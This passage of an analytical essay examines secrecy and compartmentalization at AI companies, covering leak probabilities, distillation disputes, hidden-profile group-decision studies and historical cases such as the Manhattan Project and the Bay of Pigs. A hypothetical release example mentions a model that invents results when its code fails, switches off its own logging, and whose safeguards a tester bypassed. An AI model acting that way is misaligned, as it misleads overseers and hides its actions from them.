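Other work has focused on level 5, the top of the scale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets requirements for data centers that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states, and the think tank IFP published a proposal for a national effort to reach that level. Some companies may have been far from it. RAND's level 2 already requires model weights to stay on servers, but a speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said developers sometimes still kept them on researchers' laptops.

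A company's own AI tools create a newer problem. If a coding assistant can read all of the company's code, it may repeat a Juniper secret to an engineer who isn't cleared for Juniper. The access list then has to cover the assistant as well as the staff.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that each person who knows about Juniper has a 1% chance of leaking it in any given year, and that one person's leak has nothing to do with another's. The chance that a particular person keeps quiet is 99%. The chance that everyone does is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each person. With *N* people and a yearly probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is therefore:

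1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

On this estimate, the chance of a leak within a year is about 18% for 20 people, 87% for 200 and 99% for 500. Cutting the list from 500 to 200 would exclude 300 people from any discussion of Juniper, and the secret would still probably get out within a year. To keep the yearly risk below 10%, the company could tell at most ten people. Over five years, even a group of 20 has a 63% chance of leaking.

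If the 1% figure is about right, restricting a secret to a group doesn't help much unless the group is very small. A medium-sized group may be the worst choice, since it shuts out most of the company without keeping the secret for long.

But compartments can reduce how much each leak gives away. Suppose that 500 employees hold 25 secrets. If everyone knows all 25, one careless or dishonest person can leak all of them. If the company divides its employees into 25 compartments of 20, with one secret each, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 99%, but each secret has only an 18% chance of getting out, and the company loses four or five in an average year. These numbers illustrate Amodei's argument about compute multipliers. Dividing secrets this way works well for methods that people can use separately, but badly for facts that people have to combine to judge a strategy.

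The formula assumes that leaks are independent, which they often aren't. Layoffs, a scandal or a rival's hiring spree can affect everyone in the same year. Suppose that nine years out of ten are calm, with a 0.2% chance of a leak per person, and the tenth is bad, with an 8.2% chance, so that the average is still 1%.

| People who know | Independent, 1% every year | Calm year | Bad year | Average over all ten years |
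|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 4% | 82% | 12% |
| 200 | 87% | 33% | Almost 100% | 40% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% | Almost 100% | 67% |

When leaks cluster like this, large groups keep secrets better than the simple formula predicts, because many of the leaks come in the same year and a secret can only come out once. Small circles still help, but they can't be relied on in years with many leaks, which are also likely to be the years when employees most want to argue about strategy.

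The size of the group probably changes *p* as well. In a group of ten, a leaker is one of only ten suspects, which should discourage leaks. But spies and recruiters will also concentrate on those ten people. In a 2001 economic model of trade secrets, described below, sharing is dangerous because of this second effect.

Nobody has measured *p* for AI companies. In a 2016 paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate it for conspiracies, using three that had been exposed: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and a scandal over the FBI's forensic evidence. His most cautious estimate was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% risk of exposure, and an AI company of 500 people would leak about once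 in 500 years, so it would have little need for tents.

Critics found several faults in this. All three conspiracies had been exposed, and having no information about those that stayed secret made Grimes overestimate how likely people are to leak. Counting tens of thousands of NSA staff as keepers of the surveillance secret had the opposite effect, since many of them probably didn't know it. And for groups that shrink as members die, his formula let the total chance of exposure fall over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again.

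The leak rate for conspirators, whatever it is, doesn't transfer well to AI researchers, because someone who exposes a government's crime may go to prison or into exile, while someone who takes a training method to a rival may get a large raise. A yearly rate of 1% could be too high or too low, but AI companies clearly leak far more often than once in 500 years.

### What economists' models leave out

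In *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (2001), the economist Thomas Rønde modeled a firm whose employees work better when they share information. Sharing also makes each employee more valuable to competitors, who can gain more of the firm's knowledge from a single hire. The firm may therefore limit sharing, accepting less efficient production to reduce damaging departures.

Mariagiovanna Baccara and Heski Bar-Isaac studied a similar choice in *How to Organize Crime* (2008). In their model, members of a criminal group can hold incriminating information about one another. Each such link encourages trust and cooperation, since anyone who cheats can expect punishment. But it also makes the group more vulnerable, because when the police catch a member, they can reach everyone that member has information about.

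They found that the best arrangement could be small, separate cells or a hierarchy in which one person holds the information about everybody else, depending partly on how likely the police are to catch each member. AI companies differ from criminal gangs in that their secrets are mostly about technology rather than about their members. But the hierarchy resembles a company where only the chief executive knows about every project.

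Both models include a benefit from sharing information, which is more efficient production in Rønde's and cooperation in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's. Neither includes the chance that a well-informed employee talks the leaders out of a mistake. That benefit might be large for a company whose worst mistakes could be very harmful. If so, the level of secrecy that is best in these models is too high for such a company.

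### DeepSeek and distillation

Tents don't stop distillation, because a rival can do it from ordinary customer accounts by sending a model a very large number of questions and saving the answers. A company can defend against this more directly by looking for accounts that ask questions in bulk, limiting how much each customer can use, or showing less of the model's reasoning. With o1, OpenAI showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A company could also decide not to sell its best model, but that wouldn't require hiding the model from its own staff.

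SiliconANGLE reported that the DeepSeek dispute sped up OpenAI's internal restrictions, perhaps because some of them were already overdue. DeepSeek's success may also have made OpenAI's remaining secrets seem more valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of better algorithms. (DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.) A company short of chips has more reason to want other companies' methods, and compartments do protect those.

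The dispute has since grown beyond the two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic warned the US government about DeepSeek's R1 model, according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* found no published ruling directly on whether distillation is trade secret misappropriation. The closest case it discusses involved a bot that collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held that collecting the quotes this way could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Stronger law or better monitoring of customers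 would do more against distillation than further compartmentalization would, and neither would keep facts from employees.

### What got out anyway

Strawberry is the best-documented test of whether a tent keeps secrets in. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a promising research project called Q*. In July 2024, after seeing an internal document about the plans, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and was meant to improve the models' reasoning. But its source said the way Strawberry worked was a closely held secret even inside OpenAI, and the story didn't explain the method. So the tent failed to hide the project's existence, name or purpose, but it seems to have kept the method out of the press.

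OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek showed a reasoning model on November 20, less than ten weeks later, and Alibaba and Google followed before the end of the year. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. It also published R1's weights and a paper describing a working method for training it, though not necessarily the method OpenAI used.

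Once o1 was on sale, everyone could see that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth the effort. Rivals may also have learned something from leaks or former OpenAI staff, but they didn't need to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Knowing that an approach works saves competitors money they would otherwise have spent on failed ideas.

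Speed alone is weak evidence of theft in AI. In a 2019 case over self-driving cars, speed helped persuade a court, because a new company had shown advanced driving skills ten weeks after an executive left the rival whose code he had allegedly copied. DeepSeek took about as long to follow o1, but several companies were already working on similar ideas.

The tent may still have been worthwhile. If the method had leaked along with the name in November 2023, competitors might have had reasoning models up to ten months before OpenAI released its own. Nobody can know, because some may already have been close to building them. Even a few months' lead can be very valuable in a fast-moving industry. But that benefit mostly ended when o1 went on sale, and restrictions on discussing the basic idea protected much less after January 2025.

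Facts about capabilities and incidents seem to have leaked more easily than methods. Mills's sources, for example, described unreleased models and worrying test results. The evidence is slightly skewed, since reporters prefer stories about dangerous models to ones about training methods, and a spy who steals a method won't disclose the theft. Still, the leaked facts are the ones employees need to debate strategy. When they leak, an employee without access may learn from a news story what her colleagues weren't allowed to tell her, often in less detail and too late to object.

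## How well do groups decide when each member holds different facts?

Employees at a compartmentalized company can't count on leaks, so they mostly argue from the facts they learn in their own work. Psychologists have studied groups in roughly this position since the 1980s using hidden profiles, tasks in which members must combine their separate facts to find the best option.

### A release decision with seven facts

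Suppose Lena's company asks her and three colleagues whether to release a model. Seven equally important facts bear on the decision. Everyone knows the three that favor release: the model passed every test on the checklist, early customers like it, and it is cheap to run. Each person also knows one fact against release that the others don't.

| Person | Facts for release | Facts against release | Count |
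|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | The same three | The model invents results when its code fails | 3 to 1 for |
| Tom | The same three | It sometimes switches off its own logging | 3 to 1 for |
| Aisha | The same three | An outside tester got past its safeguards in an afternoon | 3 to 1 for |
| Ben | The same three | The team that handles incidents is short of staff this month | 3 to 1 for |
| All four together | The same three | All four | 4 to 3 against |

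If they vote without talking, release wins 4–0. Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example, in which three people judge a suspect. They share two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also holds one private piece that points to innocence. The weighted vote still produces a guilty verdict, because all three have good reason to lean towards guilt.

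Talking can help, but all four have to share their objections, because three would only tie the count. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 94% chance of coming up, because any of them can raise it, while a fact that only Tom knows has a 50% chance. The chance that all four private facts come up is about 6%. Even if each person has a 90% chance of mentioning their private fact, the chance that all four come up is only 66%. So this group will often release the model even though nobody is hiding anything.

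### What happens in the laboratory

In the classic experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 228 students at Miami University, in groups of four, to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest of each candidate's points were neutral.

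In some groups, every student read all the facts. In the others, each student's sheet listed all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each student. Together, the four students had every fact. The experimenters warned everyone that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups that had to pool their facts. Discussion didn't correct the students' first impressions and may have strengthened them slightly. In the groups with partial sheets, about 23% of students preferred A before the discussion and about 19% did afterwards. They also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, but not noticeably more of the bad points, which other group members could have told them.

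Seven of those 38 groups found the best candidate, and all seven started with at least two members who already preferred A. That is a small number of groups, but the result is discouraging for someone like Lena who objects alone.

*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which combined 65 studies from 25 years that ran versions of this experiment. Groups that brought up more of their members' private facts made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of the discussion spent on private facts mattered less, with a correlation of 0.25. So it seems more important that each fact comes up at all than that the group dwells on it. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups guessed which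 of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked mostly about what they all knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports that Lu and colleagues also found groups with a hidden profile to be eight times less likely to choose the best option than fully informed groups. If that figure is a ratio of odds, as is common in such analyses, a group that would be right 80% of the time with all the facts would be right about 33% of the time with a hidden profile.

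In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups picked the worse option even though their members wanted the same things from the choice and earned money for choosing well, so bad faith and laziness don't explain much of the failure. The effect also appears outside psychology classes. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article about medical teams, cites a study in which clinicians misdiagnosed cases significantly more often when the cases contained hidden profiles. The same article notes that Lu's meta-analysis found no difference between teams that met in person and teams that communicated by computer, so there's little reason to expect a company that argues on Slack to avoid the problem. Handing the decision to AI agents wouldn't obviously solve it either. Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 hidden-profile problems for groups of language models in 2025, and *Consilience*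 (2026) reports that the models reproduce many of the human failures.

### Which remedies work?

The obvious remedy is to tell people to share what they know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this with 281 online groups of five, each given ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message urging them to share everything relevant, and others had a facilitator, either a person or OpenAI's model GPT-4o, whose job was to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons.

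The AI facilitator often called on quiet members by name, and its groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. But 23% of its groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help, 30% with a human facilitator and 21% with the message. These differences could be due to chance.

The transcripts show why more sharing didn't lead to better decisions. Among the groups without help, 60% would have chosen the best city if they had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, but only 31% chose it. So in many groups the decisive facts never came up, and many others mentioned them but still didn't choose the best city. Each member's own sheet had favored a different city, and people may have kept judging new facts by that first impression. Whatever help they had, the groups rated their discussions as productive and their performance highly.

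First impressions may also explain why the order of a meeting matters. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, described by Nicholson and colleagues, 40% of groups that exchanged facts before stating their preferences solved the problem, compared with 7% of groups that stated their preferences first. Groups left to themselves tend to start with preferences. Nicholson and colleagues looked closely at 17 of their own student groups, and 14 had begun by asking everyone for their choice. Some students also pretended to recognize facts that weren't on their sheets, apparently to avoid seeming to have missed something.

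Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum found in 1995 that groups also exchanged information better and made better decisions when members knew who had which information. If Lena knows that Tom studied the logging, she can ask him about it. A tent makes that harder, because outsiders may not know who is inside or what they work on.

Groups shared more information and made better decisions when a minority sincerely favored another option. When experimenters assigned each member a candidate to argue for, members shared more private facts, but decisions didn't improve. In another study, groups that used a devil's advocate (someone whose role is to argue against the plan) made better decisions but reported more personal friction. Making groups answer to an outside audience improved neither their sharing nor their decisions.

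Results are mixed for the "premortem," a popular exercise in which a group imagines that its decision has failed and lists the reasons. Nicholson and colleagues tried it with 56 groups that had already picked a candidate for a university post. Of the 25 that had chosen badly, 11 switched to the best candidate, but 18 of the 31 that had chosen well switched away, so fewer groups were right afterwards than before. The researchers still judge the exercise helpful overall, based partly on a second study that had a control group. Even so, making people doubt a decision helps only if it brings out facts they lacked.

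### What exclusion costs

The laboratory groups at least had everyone in the room. To estimate what a company loses by leaving people out, it helps to use a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Imagine a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, one voter's mistakes have nothing to do with another's, and the majority decides. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, and the chance of that is:

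*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For larger groups, the calculation adds up the chances of every possible majority in the same way. If *p* is above 50%, a bigger group is more reliable.

| Who votes | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 51 informed employees | 60% | 93% |
| 51 half-informed employees | 55% | 76% |
| 51 employees without useful facts | 50% | 50% |
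| 51 misled employees | 40% | 7% |
| 3 informed leaders | 70% | 78% |
| 3 very well-informed leaders | 84% | 93% |

If secrecy lowers each employee's chance of being right from 60% to 50%, their combined judgment is no better than a coin toss, and adding more voters won't improve it. The company then has to rely on its three leaders, who together are right 78% of the time. In this example, keeping the facts from the staff lowers the company's accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though each leader is a better judge than any single employee.

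In a hidden profile, the facts each person has favor the wrong choice, so people do worse than if they knew nothing. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students with partial sheets preferred the best of three candidates 23% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. When most people are wrong for the same reason, adding more voters makes the group more likely to choose the wrong answer.

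AI companies don't put releases to a majority vote, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than forecast results, but they do show when a small informed group is the better choice. Three leaders who are each right 70% of the time beat 51 employees once the employees' accuracy falls to about 55%, and they beat even well-informed employees if each leader is right more than about 84% of the time. The election experiment fits this pattern, since 67% of the students who had read everything picked the best candidate individually before any discussion, while only 18% of the groups with partial sheets did.

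Adding poorly informed people can even make a group's decisions worse. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* tested pairs of people on perceptual tasks. Pairs of similar ability did better together than their better member did alone, but pairs of very different ability did worse. So if the facts have to stay secret, a company should probably let the people who know them decide and not poll everyone else. These results don't show whether the secrecy is necessary, and the advice assumes that the leaders have the facts, which those who handled OpenAI's Artifactory crash did not.

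The theorem's weakest assumption is that people make their mistakes independently, since colleagues read the same documents and hear the same rumors. Suppose all 51 employees rely on one official summary of the test results, and the summary is misleading 20% of the time. Each employee is right 70% of the time when the summary is sound and 20% of the time when it isn't, which still averages 60%. The majority, however, is right only about 80% of the time instead of 93%. Hiring more people can't raise that figure, because the majority is almost always wrong when the summary is misleading. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and in many expert panels. The same problem arises when three leaders depend on a single briefing.

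Sharing facts makes people better judges but also makes their judgments more alike. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between competence and independence. They accept that larger groups are more reliable but reject the idea that huge ones are infallible. A theorem they proved from more realistic assumptions (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) leads to the same view. This supports sharing facts with more people, as long as some of them look at the raw results and not only at the summary.

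### How far this applies to an AI company

Stasser and Titus chose the facts on each sheet to mislead the reader, so the 18% success rate doesn't estimate how often a company decides well. In ordinary life, facts that only one person holds often point the same way as the facts everyone knows, and a group can then do well without pooling what its members know.

Secrecy at AI companies may produce misleading sets of facts more often than chance would. Good news, such as high test scores and happy customers, can circulate freely. Security incidents and alarming test results are sensitive, so a company is more likely to restrict them. Most employees would then know the reasons for release, and only a few would know the reasons against it, as in Lena's case. But nobody has measured how often this happens, and restricted facts can also favor release, for example if a small team has quietly fixed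 a fault that everyone has heard about.

Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers who had never met and had a few minutes to make a choice that didn't affect them. Engineers who have worked together for years can write things down and return to the decision the next day, which should help. But their bosses may be in the room, and the engineers may own stock that would gain value from a release.

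The experimenters also knew the right answer, and sometimes told participants that there was one. Sharika and colleagues did, and 23 of their 44 groups found it. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* starts from the idea that people may be less likely to overlook private facts when they believe the evidence can prove an answer. People making a release decision rarely feel that it can. The facts in a release decision also don't carry equal weight. If Tom's discovery about the logging is serious enough to outweigh everything else, the group needs only his fact to decide well, but it fails if he doesn't share it, even if everyone else speaks.

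A bigger difference is that everyone in these experiments was free to talk. If a rule forbids Tom to mention the logging, even the best discussion among the four ends in a three-to-three tie. If Aisha's finding is secret too, it ends three to two for release. No facilitator or meeting format can change that, though some company-level procedures might, as a later section describes.

The experiments have also seldom tested what happens when people don't know that a fact exists. Stasser and Titus warned their students that others might know more. Nicholson and colleagues deliberately gave no such warning, and Sharika and colleagues didn't give one either. In both of those studies, slightly more than half of the groups chose correctly. These results don't show that warnings hurt, because the tasks were different and Nicholson and colleagues thought theirs was too easy. If Lena knows that Tom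 has a worrying result he can't describe, she can at least ask for a delay until someone with access has looked at it, but she has no reason to ask if she doesn't know the result exists.

Finally, these studies, like Condorcet's theorem, deal with choices that have a best answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. Strategic questions often have no such option. Lena and Ben could know all seven facts and still disagree, because she thinks no company should sell a model that hides its actions, while he thinks a delay would let a less careful rival take the market. But if they knew the same facts, they could stop arguing about the test results and argue about the risk they are willing to take.

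## What did compartmentalization do to debate in earlier secret projects?

The people in those experiments could talk freely and had little to lose. Staff on secret government projects were closer to Lena's position. They worked under real secrecy rules for months or years, and some objected to decisions that led to many deaths. Archives and official inquiries have since revealed much about who knew what in three American cases: the atomic bomb project of the Second World War, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and the failure to stop the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nobody can rerun these events with more people informed, so any claim about what would have happened is partly a guess.

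### General Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and wanted each person to know everything their job required "and nothing else." According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the project also divided employees into small teams that could not discuss one another's work. Managers split up factory blueprints so that nobody could tell from one sheet what the plant was for. Workers at one uranium plant heard a plausible but false account of what they were making.

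Groves believed that compartmentalization made people more efficient because they stuck to their own tasks. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, strongly disagreed. He had come to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, as deputy to its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. He resigned over the policy in April 1943, after about a month, saying that it meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back." He thought it would stop Los Alamos from coordinating with the project's other sites. Condon had run a large industrial laboratory, and Seidel writes in *Here's your damned organization chart* that Oppenheimer never managed to replace him.

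The policy did not loosen after he left. In June, Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, agreed on a list of what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange and who could exchange it. Groves's own scientific adviser worried that the list was too strict.

Oppenheimer won an exception to compartmentalization inside Los Alamos. From May 1943, the scientists met at a weekly colloquium on technical problems across the laboratory. Groves objected that this was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer answered that people who understood the work would also understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves let the meetings continue for the sake of morale, but banned discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules. The colloquium helped people build the bomb, but anyone arguing about the bomb's use would also have wanted to know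 the schedule.

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, described the harm done by the stricter rule in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Workers at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, didn't know that too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, and a visiting scientist found them storing it dangerously. At Los Alamos, a team of soldiers who operated calculating machines solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, partly by inventing better methods. These figures are Feynman's own, and he liked to tell a good story. Still, a manager applying Groves's rule would have said that neither group needed the information.

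The rule's record against spies is mixed. Project officials found no evidence of German espionage during the war. Soviet espionage was much more successful, above all at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, passed on secrets. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that Groves's security forces tapped phones and opened mail but did not catch a single spy there. Los Alamos had the freest discussion and the worst leaks, as Groves might have predicted, but it also held the most valuable secrets, so spies would have concentrated on it under any rule.

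### Did compartments delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said American scientists had failed to see that they could make enough uranium-235 for a weapon because the facts they needed to put together were in different compartments.

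Szilard was talking about 1940 and 1941, before the Army took charge, so this is not a verdict on Groves. Leviero reported Szilard's reasoning in the New York Times article *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. British scientists, who worked without compartmentalization, reached the crucial conclusion and passed it to the United States in mid-1941. Szilard thought the Americans should have reached it themselves by the fall of 1940.

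Other evidence supports part of this. In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why the Americans had not responded to British reports. He discovered that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of their uranium committee, had put the reports in his safe without showing them to the members. This had the same effect on the committee as compartmentalization would have, but the cause was Briggs's excessive caution.

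The eighteen-month estimate is probably too high. Szilard called his date for an earlier bomb, the spring of 1944, a "best guess." That date assumes that the government would have built enormous uranium plants just as quickly in 1941, when the United States was not yet at war. The project also succeeded, and James Franck, a physicist who had disliked the secrecy, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had needed to be unrelenting, though he called the country's wasted talent and time a "stiff price."

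### The argument over using the bomb

Most people who might have wanted a say in how the United States used the bomb did not know that it existed. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that as far as he knew, Harry Truman had not heard of the project before becoming president in April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima. In 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million from Congress for the coming year, officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who helped keep it secret from the other members.

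The Manhattan Project's secrecy was meant partly to avoid debate, as well as to protect security. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, a selection from the archives behind his history of nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders feared Congress in some ways more than Germany. The Germans probably couldn't stop the American bomb by learning about it, but Congress could, by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate.

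The scientists in Chicago did know about the bomb, and by 1945 most of their work was finished, so they had time to think about it. On June 1 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. After Compton told his staff, Franck and six colleagues wrote a reply.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on atomic weapons. Without one, they expected other countries to overcome America's head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the Allied countries in a desert or on a barren island.

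Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read any of it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists, who could write to Washington but never got a reaction.

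But officials in Washington did listen to some scientists. Four of the project's leading physicists, Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, served on a panel that advised the Interim Committee. In their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they told the committee that their colleagues disagreed about using the bomb, and they summarized the case for a demonstration. They rejected that option because they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They also said they had no special competence in political or military questions.

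In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
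| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer the same chance | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The first three rows add up to 87% who would accept military use in some circumstances, and the middle three add up to 83% who wanted some kind of demonstration first. *Unexpected Opposition*, a short history of the episode, says that someone manipulated the results to produce the 87% figure. The sum is correct, but it combines people who wanted to bomb Japan at once with people who wanted to invite its representatives to a test. The most popular option was also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a harmless explosion or an attack on a naval base. The scientists had little opportunity to ask one another what it meant, since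 they answered individually on a single afternoon and Daniels destroyed all the copies of the questions afterwards.

Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures. In January 1944, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he had argued that unless the bomb was used in the war, the public would never understand its power or accept the sacrifices peace would require. But with Germany defeated, he drafted a petition asking Truman not to use it against Japan, and 59 people in Chicago signed. He then softened it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. It had 70 signatures, including Szilard's.

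Szilard's petition met a different obstacle at each level of the project. Many workers couldn't consider signing because they didn't know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge, many who did know were willing to sign, but the military stopped the petition from circulating there. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the official reason was that the text implied the project had a usable weapon. Chicago's scientists had the facts and could discuss them, but Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. It went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy, and then to Groves, who kept it until August 1. Truman was still in Europe when it reached Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima.

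At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer hindered the petition through persuasion. Szilard had asked Edward Teller to circulate it, but when Teller consulted Oppenheimer, Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller wrote back to Szilard that the only cause he felt entitled to pursue was lifting the secrecy so that the public could learn the facts.

The scientists also had some reason to be afraid. On July 4, while the petition was circulating, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for evidence to use against Szilard. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, found lists, compiled later, that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Dannen suspects that officials used the lists to retaliate.

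Reading the petition probably wouldn't have changed Truman's decision. The signers knew little that his advisers didn't. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had told Stimson in September 1944 that America's lead might last only three or four years. The signers also hadn't seen the intercepted Japanese messages or the plans for invading Japan, so they could hardly judge whether a warning would work. On July 26, 1945, the Allies published surrender terms, which Japan's government did not accept. Szilard might well have called the terms too vague, since they didn't mention the atomic bomb or say what would happen to the emperor, but Truman could have concluded that he had already done what the petition asked.

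### The CIA's analysts and the Bay of Pigs

On April 17, 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to start the overthrow of Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200.

The CIA branch that planned the Bay of Pigs landing, under Richard Bissell, also judged its chances of success. The agency had a separate branch of analysts, but its head, Robert Amory, had no official part in the plan, even though he had fought in amphibious landings in the Pacific. At the State Department, intelligence chief Roger Hilsman asked to have his Cuba specialists study the plan. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because so few people were supposed to know about it. Yet ten days before the landing, the New York Times reported that exiles were training to fight Castro. Castro also had informers among the exiles, so the secrecy kept the plan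 from Washington's experts more than from him.

Those experts had useful things to say. An official estimate in December 1960 had judged that Castro was firmly in control and that his opponents inside Cuba posed no serious threat. President John F. Kennedy's circle could read such estimates, but nobody asked the people who wrote them whether 1,400 exiles could succeed under those conditions. The planners had first chosen a town near the Escambray Mountains, where the exiles could escape and fight as guerrillas if the landing failed. When Kennedy asked for something quieter, they moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which was surrounded by swamp and about 80 miles from the mountains. Kennedy seems to have gone on believing that the men could escape, a mistake that an analyst with a map could easily have corrected.

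Two inquiries followed. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, concluded that the agency had gathered too little information about Castro's strength and misjudged what it had. He wrote that its planners were too absorbed in the operation to judge its chances realistically, and that they hadn't left written copies of their changing plans with the president and his advisers. Bissell's side replied that Kennedy had doomed the landing by canceling an air strike against Castro's remaining planes. General Maxwell Taylor, who led the other inquiry, found that the most immediate cause of the defeat was a shortage of ammunition. He also found that officials should have recognized by about November 1960 that an operation of this size could not stay covert.

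The psychologist Irving Janis offered a different explanation in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He defined groupthink as members of a close-knit group wanting agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives seriously. In one of his examples, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took the adviser Arthur Schlesinger aside and told him to stop raising doubts. Schlesinger had written memos against the invasion but said little in the meetings, and he later regretted not saying more.

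Later research has weakened this explanation. The organizational psychologist Roderick Kramer went through newly available records for a 1998 paper and concluded that Kennedy had worried more about domestic politics than about harmony in his team. Kennedy had inherited the plan from President Eisenhower, and canceling it would have made him look soft on Castro. His advisers had also worked together for less than three months, which is little time for a group to become close-knit. Kennedy and his senior advisers did hear dissent on April 4, when Senator William Fulbright attacked the plan, but Kennedy went ahead anyway.

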